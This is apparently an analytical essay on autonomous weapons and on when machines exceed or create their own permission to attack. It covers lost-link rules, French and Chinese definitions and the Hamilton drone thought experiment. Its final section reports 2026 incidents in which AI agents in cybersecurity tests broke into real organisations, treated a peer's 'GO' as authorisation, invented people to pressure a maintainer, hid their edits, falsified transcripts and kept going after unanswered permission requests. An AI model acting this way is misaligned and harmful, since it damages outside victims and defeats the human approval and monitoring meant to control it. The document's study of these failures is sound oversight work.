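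A surrender is even harder for the drone to recognise. The law protects fighters who express an intention to surrender, but a profile built to find launchers contains nothing about their crews. If a crew climbs out and raises a white flag, the drone still detects a launcher, and its missile would probably kill people who are no longer lawful targets. Software that recognised white flags would help, although an enemy could then raise one over every launcher. A system that fires only at incoming missiles does not have this problem.

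In a ceasefire, the government withdraws its permission to attack a launcher, but the launcher looks the same and may not have moved, so a drone's camera cannot detect the change. The drone needs a message or a clock to register it. If the two sides agree in advance to stop at noon, the commander can set every permission to end by then. If the truce comes suddenly, she can recall the drones she can reach, but the others may go on attacking until their permissions expire.

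How soon a side can promise that its fire will stop therefore depends on the longest-lasting weapon it cannot recall. The drones will stop within half an hour at most, but up to 100 of the 1,000 scattered mines could still be live a month later. Amended Protocol II requires the parties to clear, remove, destroy or maintain minefields without delay once active hostilities end, but clearance takes time, and live mines can still explode in the meantime.

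Rules of engagement can also change while a drone is in the air. Soldiers get a new card in a different colour, whereas a drone could report the version number of the rules it is using. It should apply a tighter rule as soon as it receives it, but wait for a second message from the operator before applying a looser one. This would limit the damage from an error in the text, since a wrongly tightened rule usually leads to a missed attack, while a wrongly loosened one may lead to deaths. If a drone does not confirm the new version, the operator has to assume it is still using the old one.

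### The tanks that scattered

In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives, and the last sighting is 20 minutes old. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in that time, so each one may be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, except where woods or rivers are impassable.

A model of tank is not a specific target group under the directive, so whether the operator's selection still holds depends on whether the drones can tell the selected tanks from others of the same model. Suppose there were ten tanks in the formation, and 15 others are spread evenly over the whole circle. If the swarm is equally likely to find any tank within reach of the original position, the odds worsen quickly:

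| Time since the sighting | Distance a tank can cover | Area | Other tanks in that area, on average | Chance that a tank the swarm finds is one of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 sq km | 0.9 | 91% |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 sq km | 3.8 | 73% |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 15 | 40% |

The selection arguably survives, because the operator chose ten particular tanks rather than an area, and they are the same tanks after they move apart. At five minutes, the swarm might meet the directive's standard for homing missiles that lock on after launch, which requires operators to make it likely that the seeker finds only the selected targets. At 20 minutes, more than half of the tanks the swarm could find are tanks nobody selected.

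A boundary around the search area does not solve this, because it limits where the drones look but does not identify which tanks belonged to the formation. Just Security considers the swarm's authority uncertain even with a boundary. The safest answer is the strict lost-link rule, under which the selection holds only for tanks that a drone has tracked continuously. A swarm that attacked the others without a new selection would be selecting tanks by type, so it would need senior approval as an autonomous weapon unless an exemption applied.

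The answer may be different under the law of armed conflict, because an enemy tank is a military objective whether or not it was in the formation. The law prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report that some experts read this phrase as allowing a class of targets, while others argue that for autonomous weapons it must mean one specific target. On the broader reading, the swarm could lawfully attack any enemy tank in the circle, if the attack met the other legal requirements. But tanks that scattered to find cover may now be between houses, so an estimate of civilian harm made for the open field would no longer be valid.

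### When does a modified weapon need a new review?

Senior officials approve a particular weapon for particular uses, and that approval can also lapse. Under the directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. An ordinary weapon converted into an autonomous one also needs a senior review, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for local defence.

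The directive does not define "substantially". For the launcher-hunting drone, a correction to the battery display would not count as a substantial change, while adding supply lorries to the target profile almost certainly would. A retrained recognition program is harder to classify. It may find the same launchers more reliably on average and still make new mistakes, such as firing at a crane that the old version ignored. Testers could run both versions on the same images and look for objects that only the new one would attack. If they found any that mattered, it would be hard to argue that the old approval still applied.

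The clause on new reviews covers modified versions, so it does not obviously apply when an unmodified drone is sent from a desert to a city. However, the directive elsewhere requires combatant commanders to use weapons in line with their design, testing and approval. The armed services must also monitor changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. A commander therefore could not treat approval for the desert as approval for the city just because the software was the same. Commanders also need senior approval to modify a weapon in the field so that it operates outside the exemptions.

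Reviews take time, and a dangerous weapon may need a quick repair. The Patriot batteries in Iraq destroyed two friendly aircraft ten days apart. The directive requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. One way to reconcile speed with review would be to require only a short test for changes that narrow what a weapon attacks, and the full process for changes that widen it.

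The directive also requires a legal review of any intended modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon needs no senior review. The main treaty rule, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article does not define "new", which leaves states to decide when an update makes a weapon new. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its directive is more explicit about modifications than the treaty.

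The counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed in September 2026 favours reusing old approvals. It limits repeat safety reviews and gives legal reviewers about 10 days to finish once they have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials may also grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports. An end date is useful because someone then has to review a system that went into service with incomplete paperwork. An autonomous interceptor that needs senior review under the directive would presumably still need it.

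The White House memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Just Security has called for the updated directive to clarify what counts as a specific target group. The drafters could also set a time limit after which an operator must reselect a moving group, and could classify any update to a weapon that expands what it will attack as a substantial change.

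## What does it mean for a system to authorise itself?

A person had decided beforehand whether the launcher-hunting drone's permission would continue, lapse or pass to another vehicle. A system authorises itself when it creates or widens its own permission without human approval and then acts on that permission. People sometimes use "self-authorised" more loosely for any shot that nobody approved individually, which would cover nearly every automatic defence system in service.

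### Applying, interpreting, widening and creating permission

A machine with standing permission has to determine whether the permission applies to what its sensors detect. The French Defense Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that protects US warships at close range. Once in service, the gun detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention. People set the conditions a target has to meet, so the gun is applying their permission.

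Sometimes the machine also has to resolve an ambiguity in its rules. Suppose the drone finds a launcher parked across the edge of its 5 km by 5 km square, with the cab inside and the rocket tubes outside. The order covers "any launcher in the square", which could be read to include or exclude this one. Software that picks one reading is interpreting the commander's permission. This is still risky, because a program that resolved every doubt in favour of firing would attack more than she had in mind without ever breaking her order. She could require the drone to hold fire or send her a query whenever two readings lead to different actions.

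Now suppose a launcher drives out of the square at minute 20, and the software moves the boundary 2 km east so that the drone can follow and attack it. No reading of "in the square" allows this. The drone has widened its own limits, which is self-authorisation even if the target is a real enemy launcher and the commander would have approved the shot.

A system can also give itself a new mission. Suppose the commander has ordered two drones to attack launchers. Drone 1 has used up its missiles when its camera picks up an enemy headquarters. It sends drone 2 a request to attack the building, and drone 2's software accepts. The two drones together have authorised themselves, because no human took part, even though neither drone approved its own request. A computer on the ground that granted such requests automatically would have the same effect. If the commander's order already covered handovers,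 taking over an attack on a launcher would not be self-authorisation.

The hardest distinction to make is between interpreting a limit and widening it. One test is whether the commander, shown her order and the shot, would accept that the order could have meant this. She might accept a shot at the launcher on the boundary but not at the one 2 km beyond it. If her order had said "near the wood" instead of giving coordinates, the test would often have no clear answer, which is a good reason to give machines numerical limits.

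### The French definition

The French Defense Ethics Committee, which advises the minister of the armed forces, separates weapons that France should refuse from weapons it may use by whether the machine can change its own rules. The committee describes a fully autonomous lethal weapon as "capable of changing its own rules of operation", particularly on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. Such a weapon can also compute decisions and act on them without human command assessing the situation.

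A *partially* autonomous lethal weapon may also identify, classify and engage targets. But commanders assign it these tasks after assessing the situation, and they limit the time, area and conditions. The weapon cannot take "lethal initiatives" that would alter its scope. It needs safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

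The French terms don't match the American ones. A weapon that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous under the US directive, but would be only partially autonomous under the French definition if it kept to the limits commanders had set.

The committee recommends that France refuse to use, make or export fully autonomous lethal weapons. It argues that they would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the country's leaders are free to decide how to use the armed forces. It also argues that nobody could be sure the weapons would comply with the law of armed conflict, and that they would offend military ethics. It still recommends that France continue research, partly to learn how to defend itself against such weapons if an enemy uses them.

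For partially autonomous weapons, the committee recommends conditions that would rule out both kinds of self-authorisation:

- Commanders set a framework for each mission, including the target, the limits of time and space, and the rules of engagement. The weapon must never be able to depart from it without their intervention.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission.
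- In an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework.
- One weapon must not be able to give another a mission outside the original framework unless commanders have approved it first.

Under the last of these conditions, drone 2 could not have accepted the attack on the headquarters.

Two passages make the line less firm. In one, the committee accepts that in exceptional cases, overriding a weapon's specifications could bring an operational advantage that commanders might find acceptable. It doesn't specify whether a person or the machine would do the overriding, though its rule on emergencies implies that commanders would have to agree. In the other, the committee acknowledges that a *partially* autonomous weapon may contain learning software that can change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. By the committee's own definition,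 that ability is the mark of a fully autonomous weapon. The passage is consistent with the definition only if the test is whether the machine can put a change into effect without human approval. The committee also prefers to keep machine learning for periods when the weapon is not in use, so that people retain control over the changes, which supports this reading.

Two French statements make human approval explicit. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron said he was "categorically opposed" to fully autonomous weapons, because someone has to take responsibility for the decision to fire. In May 2021 Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said that France would always refuse to leave life-and-death decisions to a machine beyond human control. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, reports both statements in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*.

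France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, gives a more exact test. It would prohibit systems that can set their own objectives, or that can modify their initial programme or mission framework "without any human validation". Humans would have to approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters. Under this wording, a drone could propose a new boundary and wait for approval, but could not move the boundary by itself. The word "substantial" leaves some room for argument, since a shift of 50 metres might not count.

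In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' later *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the same ethics committee advises that systems should let commanders and their delegates adjust the level of automation as circumstances change, for example during a saturation attack. A machine may therefore get more freedom during a battle only if a person grants it.

### China's five criteria

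China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also separates weapons into an unacceptable group and an acceptable one. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** humans neither intervene nor have control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, there is no way to stop it.
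- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

China suggests a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers. It would accept highly autonomous weapons only if they always remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

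China's criterion, evolution, comes closest to the French one, but it concerns a machine's capabilities, whereas the French criterion concerns its permissions. A drone might learn during a mission to recognise launchers under camouflage nets. Its capabilities would have grown, perhaps more than anyone expected, but its permission would still cover only launchers in the same square until minute 30. Conversely, a few lines of ordinary code could let a drone move the square's boundary without learning anything. That drone would meet the French criterion but not China's.

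The impossibility of termination matters for a different reason. Someone who can stop a weapon can also stop it after it has widened its own limits, provided that he notices in time and the link works. But a stop button does not give anyone's approval to what the weapon has already attacked. The definitions therefore treat the following invented weapons quite differently:

| Weapon | French Defense Ethics Committee, 2021 | France, 2024 | China, 2022 |
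|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its own search boundary, but operators can stop it | Refuse | Prohibit | Outside the ban |
| Keeps to fixed limits, but operators cannot recall it | Partially autonomous, so allowed with safeguards | Regulate | Outside the ban, but not "acceptable" either |
| Attacks everything that moves in a fixed area, cannot be stopped and does not learn | Not fully autonomous, but unlawful to use | Prohibit as indiscriminate | Outside the ban |
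| The same weapon, with learning that expands its functions and changes its rules | Refuse | Prohibit | Ban |

The third weapon has four of China's five characteristics and falls outside the proposed ban only because it does not learn. Using it would still break the law of armed conflict. This example shows that a ban requiring all five characteristics would add little to existing law.

Gerald Mako makes a similar criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Mako finds that China kept this cumulative threshold through the expert meetings of 2025, and that the threshold leaves out many capabilities China is developing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also said that China supports negotiating a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", after agreement on definitions and scope.

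### The argument from human authority

Some would say that all of these definitions describe something impossible, because a machine has no place in the chain of command and so has no authority to give, to itself or to anything else. On this view, if the drone fires 2 km outside its square, it has fired without permission, either because it malfunctioned or because someone misused it. Similarly, a cash machine that pays out €500 to a customer with a limit of €300 has made an error, and the limit is still €300.

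The argument has support in law and in official doctrine. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), government experts' working draft of elements for a possible treaty, states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The French Defense Ethics Committee reasons that a partially autonomous weapon is a thing, so it cannot be held responsible. The committee therefore says that a commander *delegates authority* to a lower commander but *assigns tasks* to a machine.

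The committee also points out that people write all of a system's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. It reports that some experts consider a machine's ability to "modify its own programming" a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed that ability too.

The argument is convincing as a claim about who can give permission. It implies that a commander can't defend an unlawful attack by saying that the drone authorised it, just as a battery commander can't defend one by citing an order from someone who had no power to give it.

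But "permission" here can mean either what the commander allowed or the set of conditions in the software that releases the missile. In the harbour, the encoded conditions covered the speedboat but the commander's permission did not. A machine can change the encoded conditions, which determine whether it fires, but not what its commander allowed. Changing those conditions can reasonably be called "self-authorisation", as long as nobody takes that to mean the resulting shot has valid authority.

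"Malfunction" and "misuse" also don't cover every case. Suppose engineers build a drone to adjust its search area to find more launchers. Testers confirm that it does this, and a commander uses it exactly as the manual recommends. If the drone then moves its boundary over a village, no part has failed and no user has broken an instruction. The error was probably in the engineers' specification. But then the fault lies in a permission that people gave, and the question becomes how broad such a permission may be.

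### When a broad permission has the same effect

Two drones can run the same code and fire the same missile at the same launcher, with the same danger to anyone standing beside it, when only one of them has authorised itself. In this example, both attack a launcher 2 km east of the original square at minute 20. The first drone authorised itself, because it had permission for only the 25 square kilometres of the original square and its software moved the boundary. The second did not, because its commander had allowed its software to shift the square by up to 2 km north or south and up to 2 km east or west. It could therefore attack launchers anywhere in an area 9 km by 9 km, or 81 square kilometres.

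If the second commander did her job, the difference matters in practice. She knew that the drone might attack anywhere in the 81 square kilometres, so she could check all of it for villages and friendly troops before deciding whether to accept the risk. Nobody made that check for the extra 56 square kilometres in which the first drone might have fired.

The comparison can be put more generally. Let *r*₀ be the rules that the software has at launch, and let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be all the other sets of rules it could reach without human approval. Let *F*(*r*) be the situations in which it fires under rules *r*. Approving the drone as it is at launch covers only *F*(*r*₀). To approve everything the drone might do, the commander would have to approve:

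*F*(*r*₀) ∪ *F*(*r*₁) ∪ *F*(*r*₂) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined. If the software cannot change its rules, only the first set remains, and the drone has an ordinary standing permission. If the software can change its rules in ways that the commander knows and has approved, the drone still has a standing permission, though a more complicated one. If it can learn new rules that nobody could list before launch, she cannot approve the full set. That is a good reason to forbid such learning during a mission. The committee's advice to clearly specify the conditions for it seems too weak.

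A commander could get round all this by writing a permission so broad that the drone never needed to change it, such as "attack anything that threatens the mission, wherever it is, until further notice". The drone would not meet the French definition of a fully autonomous weapon, since its rules would stay the same. But the commander would have decided almost nothing about whom it attacks, and the people in its path would be no safer than if it had set its own rules.

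A ban on self-authorisation therefore needs a second rule that limits how much a human may authorise. The French committee would require every mission to have a framework that specifies a target and limits on time and space. The Geneva draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC (2026) regards this as an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The order to attack anything that threatens the mission would break both rules. The authorisation covering 81 square kilometres might satisfy them if the commander had good information about the whole area.

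### Does France forbid only what no army wants?

Commanders want weapons that follow orders, so promising to give up weapons that don't may be no sacrifice. Jeangène Vilmer raises this objection himself and calls it a legitimate concern. He accepts that no one wants a fully autonomous weapon, because one that set its own rules would be unpredictable and so "militarily useless". On this view, the promise serves mainly to make autonomous weapons that do follow orders look respectable. He says these could already include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, and the American drone ship *Sea Hunter*.

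He answers that the committee did not intend to legitimise anything. He argues that armed forces will add autonomy by degrees, although people tend to treat a weapon as either autonomous or not. The new category draws attention to weapons that armies will actually buy. Whether their use is acceptable depends on the conditions.

This answer is fair for the committee's purpose, but it depends almost entirely on the conditions. They are recommendations to one ministry, and some are loosely worded. For example, the committee asks for emergency deactivation systems only "if necessary".

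The objection also assumes that armies must choose between full autonomy and none. An army that would never buy a drone with no commander might still want one that could follow a launcher over a boundary while jammed, or retask its neighbours when the enemy destroyed half the swarm. These functions are useful, but each lets software change a limit that a commander set. The committee's remark about exceptional overriding shows that the temptation is real. The committee also warns that terrorist groups and some states may seek fully autonomous weapons regardless of the effects on civilians or even on their own troops. France's 2024 test would exclude such functions unless a human approved the change or had already approved its limits. This is a real sacrifice, because a jammed drone cannot contact a human for approval. China's five criteria are much more exposed to the objection, since an army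 could adopt all these functions and still keep a stop button.

### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

The best-known story of a weapon that escapes its operator's control is a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a drone is trained with points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator must approve each attack. When the operator refuses an attack, the drone can't earn the points, so it kills the operator. Its trainers then penalise it for killing the operator, so it instead destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

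Many news reports presented this as a simulation the Air Force had run. Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The Air Force had never run the experiment, though he thought the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence that any system has authorised itself.

It does illustrate how a badly chosen score could reward a system for removing a human veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten sites worth 10 points each and that the operator refuses three attacks. A drone that obeys scores 70, and one that kills the operator and attacks every site scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to 50, so obeying now scores higher. But if the trainers forget to penalise an attack on the communications tower, a drone that destroys it and then attacks every site still scores 100.

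The drone in the story removes the person who could veto its attacks, without rewriting its rules or giving itself a new mission. This helps it only if it can fire without approval. If its permission to attack ended whenever the link was lost, and attacks without approval earned no points, destroying the tower would reduce its score. The strictest of the lost-link rules would therefore remove the drone's incentive to destroy the tower as well as limit its fire, provided that the drone couldn't change the software enforcing the rule.

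## Have AI systems acted against targets without permission?

The best-known disputes about autonomous weapons do not show a weapon expanding its own permission to use force. The Patriot batteries of 2003 applied criteria that people had written. Even if the Kargu-2 and the V2U selected their own targets, their users may have permitted it before launch. A case could still have occurred without becoming public, because the evidence would probably be in mission logs that armed forces keep secret.

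The evidence from computer networks is much better. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute each reported that AI agents had acted against real organisations without authorisation. An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and work through many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. All these cases arose in cybersecurity tests in which testers had asked the agents to break into something. Like a weapon with standing permission, the agents were allowed to attack some targets, but they went on to attack others.

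### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did so during an internal test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents were told to use one specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems, and took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry.

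OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out the flags another way, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and reject the flags.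 They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew they were exceeding their permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task.

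In one exchange that comes close to self-authorisation, an agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm there. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" No human took part. This is much like drone 2 accepting drone 1's request to attack the headquarters, except that the first agent had already recognised that the target was off limits.

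OpenAI's training may partly explain this. The company trains some agents to work together and believes the unauthorised messaging began as an extension of that training. An agent might have treated a peer's message as a proper instruction. But this does not explain why some agents called the attack unauthorised and still went ahead without waiting for approval.

Some agents held back. One declined to join because the attack was "clearly unethical". Another asked its peers whether it could email the owner of a dataset from a system they had broken into, and dropped the idea when one vetoed it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board during the main phase joined the attack. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. We can infer little about restraint from the tens of thousands of agents that never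 used the board, since most of them may never have had the chance to take part.

OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products, such as classifiers that block dangerous activity and automatic review of an agent's actions. It also wasn't running the monitors that read agents' reasoning. The company reports that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim about the monitors may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of this behaviour.

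In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI discovered the breach only after an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

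The numbers are somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI's account agrees on the main points, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because OpenAI supplied the data for both investigations.

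### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The task was again to find a flag, this time on another machine in a made-up company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. But Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic also ran the tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, though the models had their normal safety training.

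The prompt implied that any machine Claude could reach was part of the simulation. Claude therefore acted on a permission based on a false assumption, as the harbour system did when it fired on the speedboat.

During the runs, however, signs appeared that the targets were real, and the three models involved responded differently.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
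|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database of several hundred rows | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but did not stop |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public registry, from which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it | Considered whether it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
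| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The date was correct, and the false prompt had encouraged the model's mistaken belief that the environment was staged.

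Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. Anthropic explains that when the model recognised a system as real and kept going, it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But in its detailed account, Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs, and the model apparently continued without it in the other two. Those two runs come closer to overstepping a limit, although the prompt contained no instruction to leave real companies alone.

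Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their conduct matches what people want). This seems fair for the research model but less so for Opus 4.7. The company hopes newer models behave better, since the newest was the one that stopped, but it acknowledges that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

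### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a case in its own laboratory on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they do not represent 19 separate decisions to act without permission.

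That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

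AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain what they could do with internet access. Under the Sanremo handbook, that omission would count as a lack of authority, but the agents acted as though it gave them permission.

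An error in some prompts also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within its scope. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent covered its tracks, which suggests that it expected someone to object, but it might have done the same if it thought the people were simulated. The behaviour may therefore have come from a poorly defined scope, from the agent knowingly exceeding its limits, or from some of both.

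The programmer Simon Willison says that in this episode AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. He is right that the testers were partly the cause, but AISI never asked the models to use false identities or pressure a volunteer. It reports that it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to do such things. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", an apt name for a system that grants a wish by means the person never wanted.

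Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed further incidents on the same day AISI's case emerged. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total includes incidents in which agents only faked their results, so not all 44 were attacks.

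### The September simulation

AISI studied the behaviour in a simulation, where the agents could not reach real victims. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The targets were outside the agents' scope, and nobody had asked for such an attack. On that description, the models exceeded a limit they had been given, and a mistaken internet connection could not have been the cause.

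The Next Web's figures cover only completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's readiness to attack and its skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds almost every time and the other only once in five attempts, their rates of completed attacks will be about 29% and 6%, even though they are equally ready to attack. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may therefore reflect Astra's greater ability, which would matter to someone studying alignment but would not change the harm to victims.

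In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, according to the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also significantly less likely to get round controls or take other unauthorised actions in realistic office settings. Both sets of results could be right, because ordinary coding and office work seldom give a model any reason to attack an outsider. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which the system card lists as a limitation.

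Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in independent evaluations described in the system card, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and continued anyway. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human approval. Socket sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings, but it takes them from OpenAI's own document. A drone that did this would ask its operator for permission and fire while the link was down. This would have met the 2012 US directive's requirement to "seek" further input, but not the 2023 requirement to "obtain" it.

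### How far does this carry over to weapons?

Most autonomous weapons in service couldn't do what these agents did. A Harpy cannot invent a person, recruit another Harpy or look for a different way to complete its task. The cyber incidents are more relevant to general-purpose models that plan attacks, assign targets within a swarm or write a weapon's software.

The Pentagon's rules on AI-written software and the White House's June 2026 call for faster adoption of AI suggest that armed forces are moving towards such uses. Neither shows that a language model controls when any weapon fires.

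The failure rates from these tests can't be applied to a weapon, because a model that plans air strikes would face conditions different from those in any of the tests. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, and Astra's rate in the simulation was 29.2%. The highest rate is nearly 7,000 times the lowest, mainly because the testers used different tasks and settings and counted different things.

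Damage from weapons is also harder to reverse. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials, and the public registry removed the malicious software after about an hour, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Even a rate of 0.004% might therefore be too high for a system that made thousands of decisions. But weapons have physical limits that software agents lack. A drone with three missiles can't attack a fourth target, regardless of how it interprets its orders, while one agent's discovery let hundreds of others join the attack on Hugging Face.

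In one respect, a test with the classifiers off may be closer to military use than an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT is. Civilian safeguards exist partly to stop a model from helping with attacks, and armed forces would have to remove or replace some of them before using a model for that purpose. Johns and colleagues found that some models refused even to answer questions about weapons control status. However, a military version would need its own filters and monitors, which these tests did not measure, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction gives real weight to the objection that nobody would field a weapon with its safeguards switched off.

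A weapon could also easily confuse a test with reality. Forces train with the same equipment that they take to war, and a model that has practised on thousands of simulated launchers might treat a real village as part of a simulation. Mythos 5 made this kind of error even though it had a calendar available. A physical switch or a protected message should therefore tell a weapon whether it is on exercise, so that it does not have to infer this from its surroundings. Opus 4.7 shows that a system may still attack even when it correctly recognises that a situation is real.

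Weapons can also be given impossible tasks. For example, the commander's 5 km by 5 km square might contain no rocket launchers. If the drone's software was trained with points for each launcher destroyed, an empty square could lead it to search beyond the boundary or mistake a crane for a launcher. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, and for asking or stopping. The drone's designers could likewise award full points in training for returning with all three missiles and correctly reporting that there was nothing to attack.

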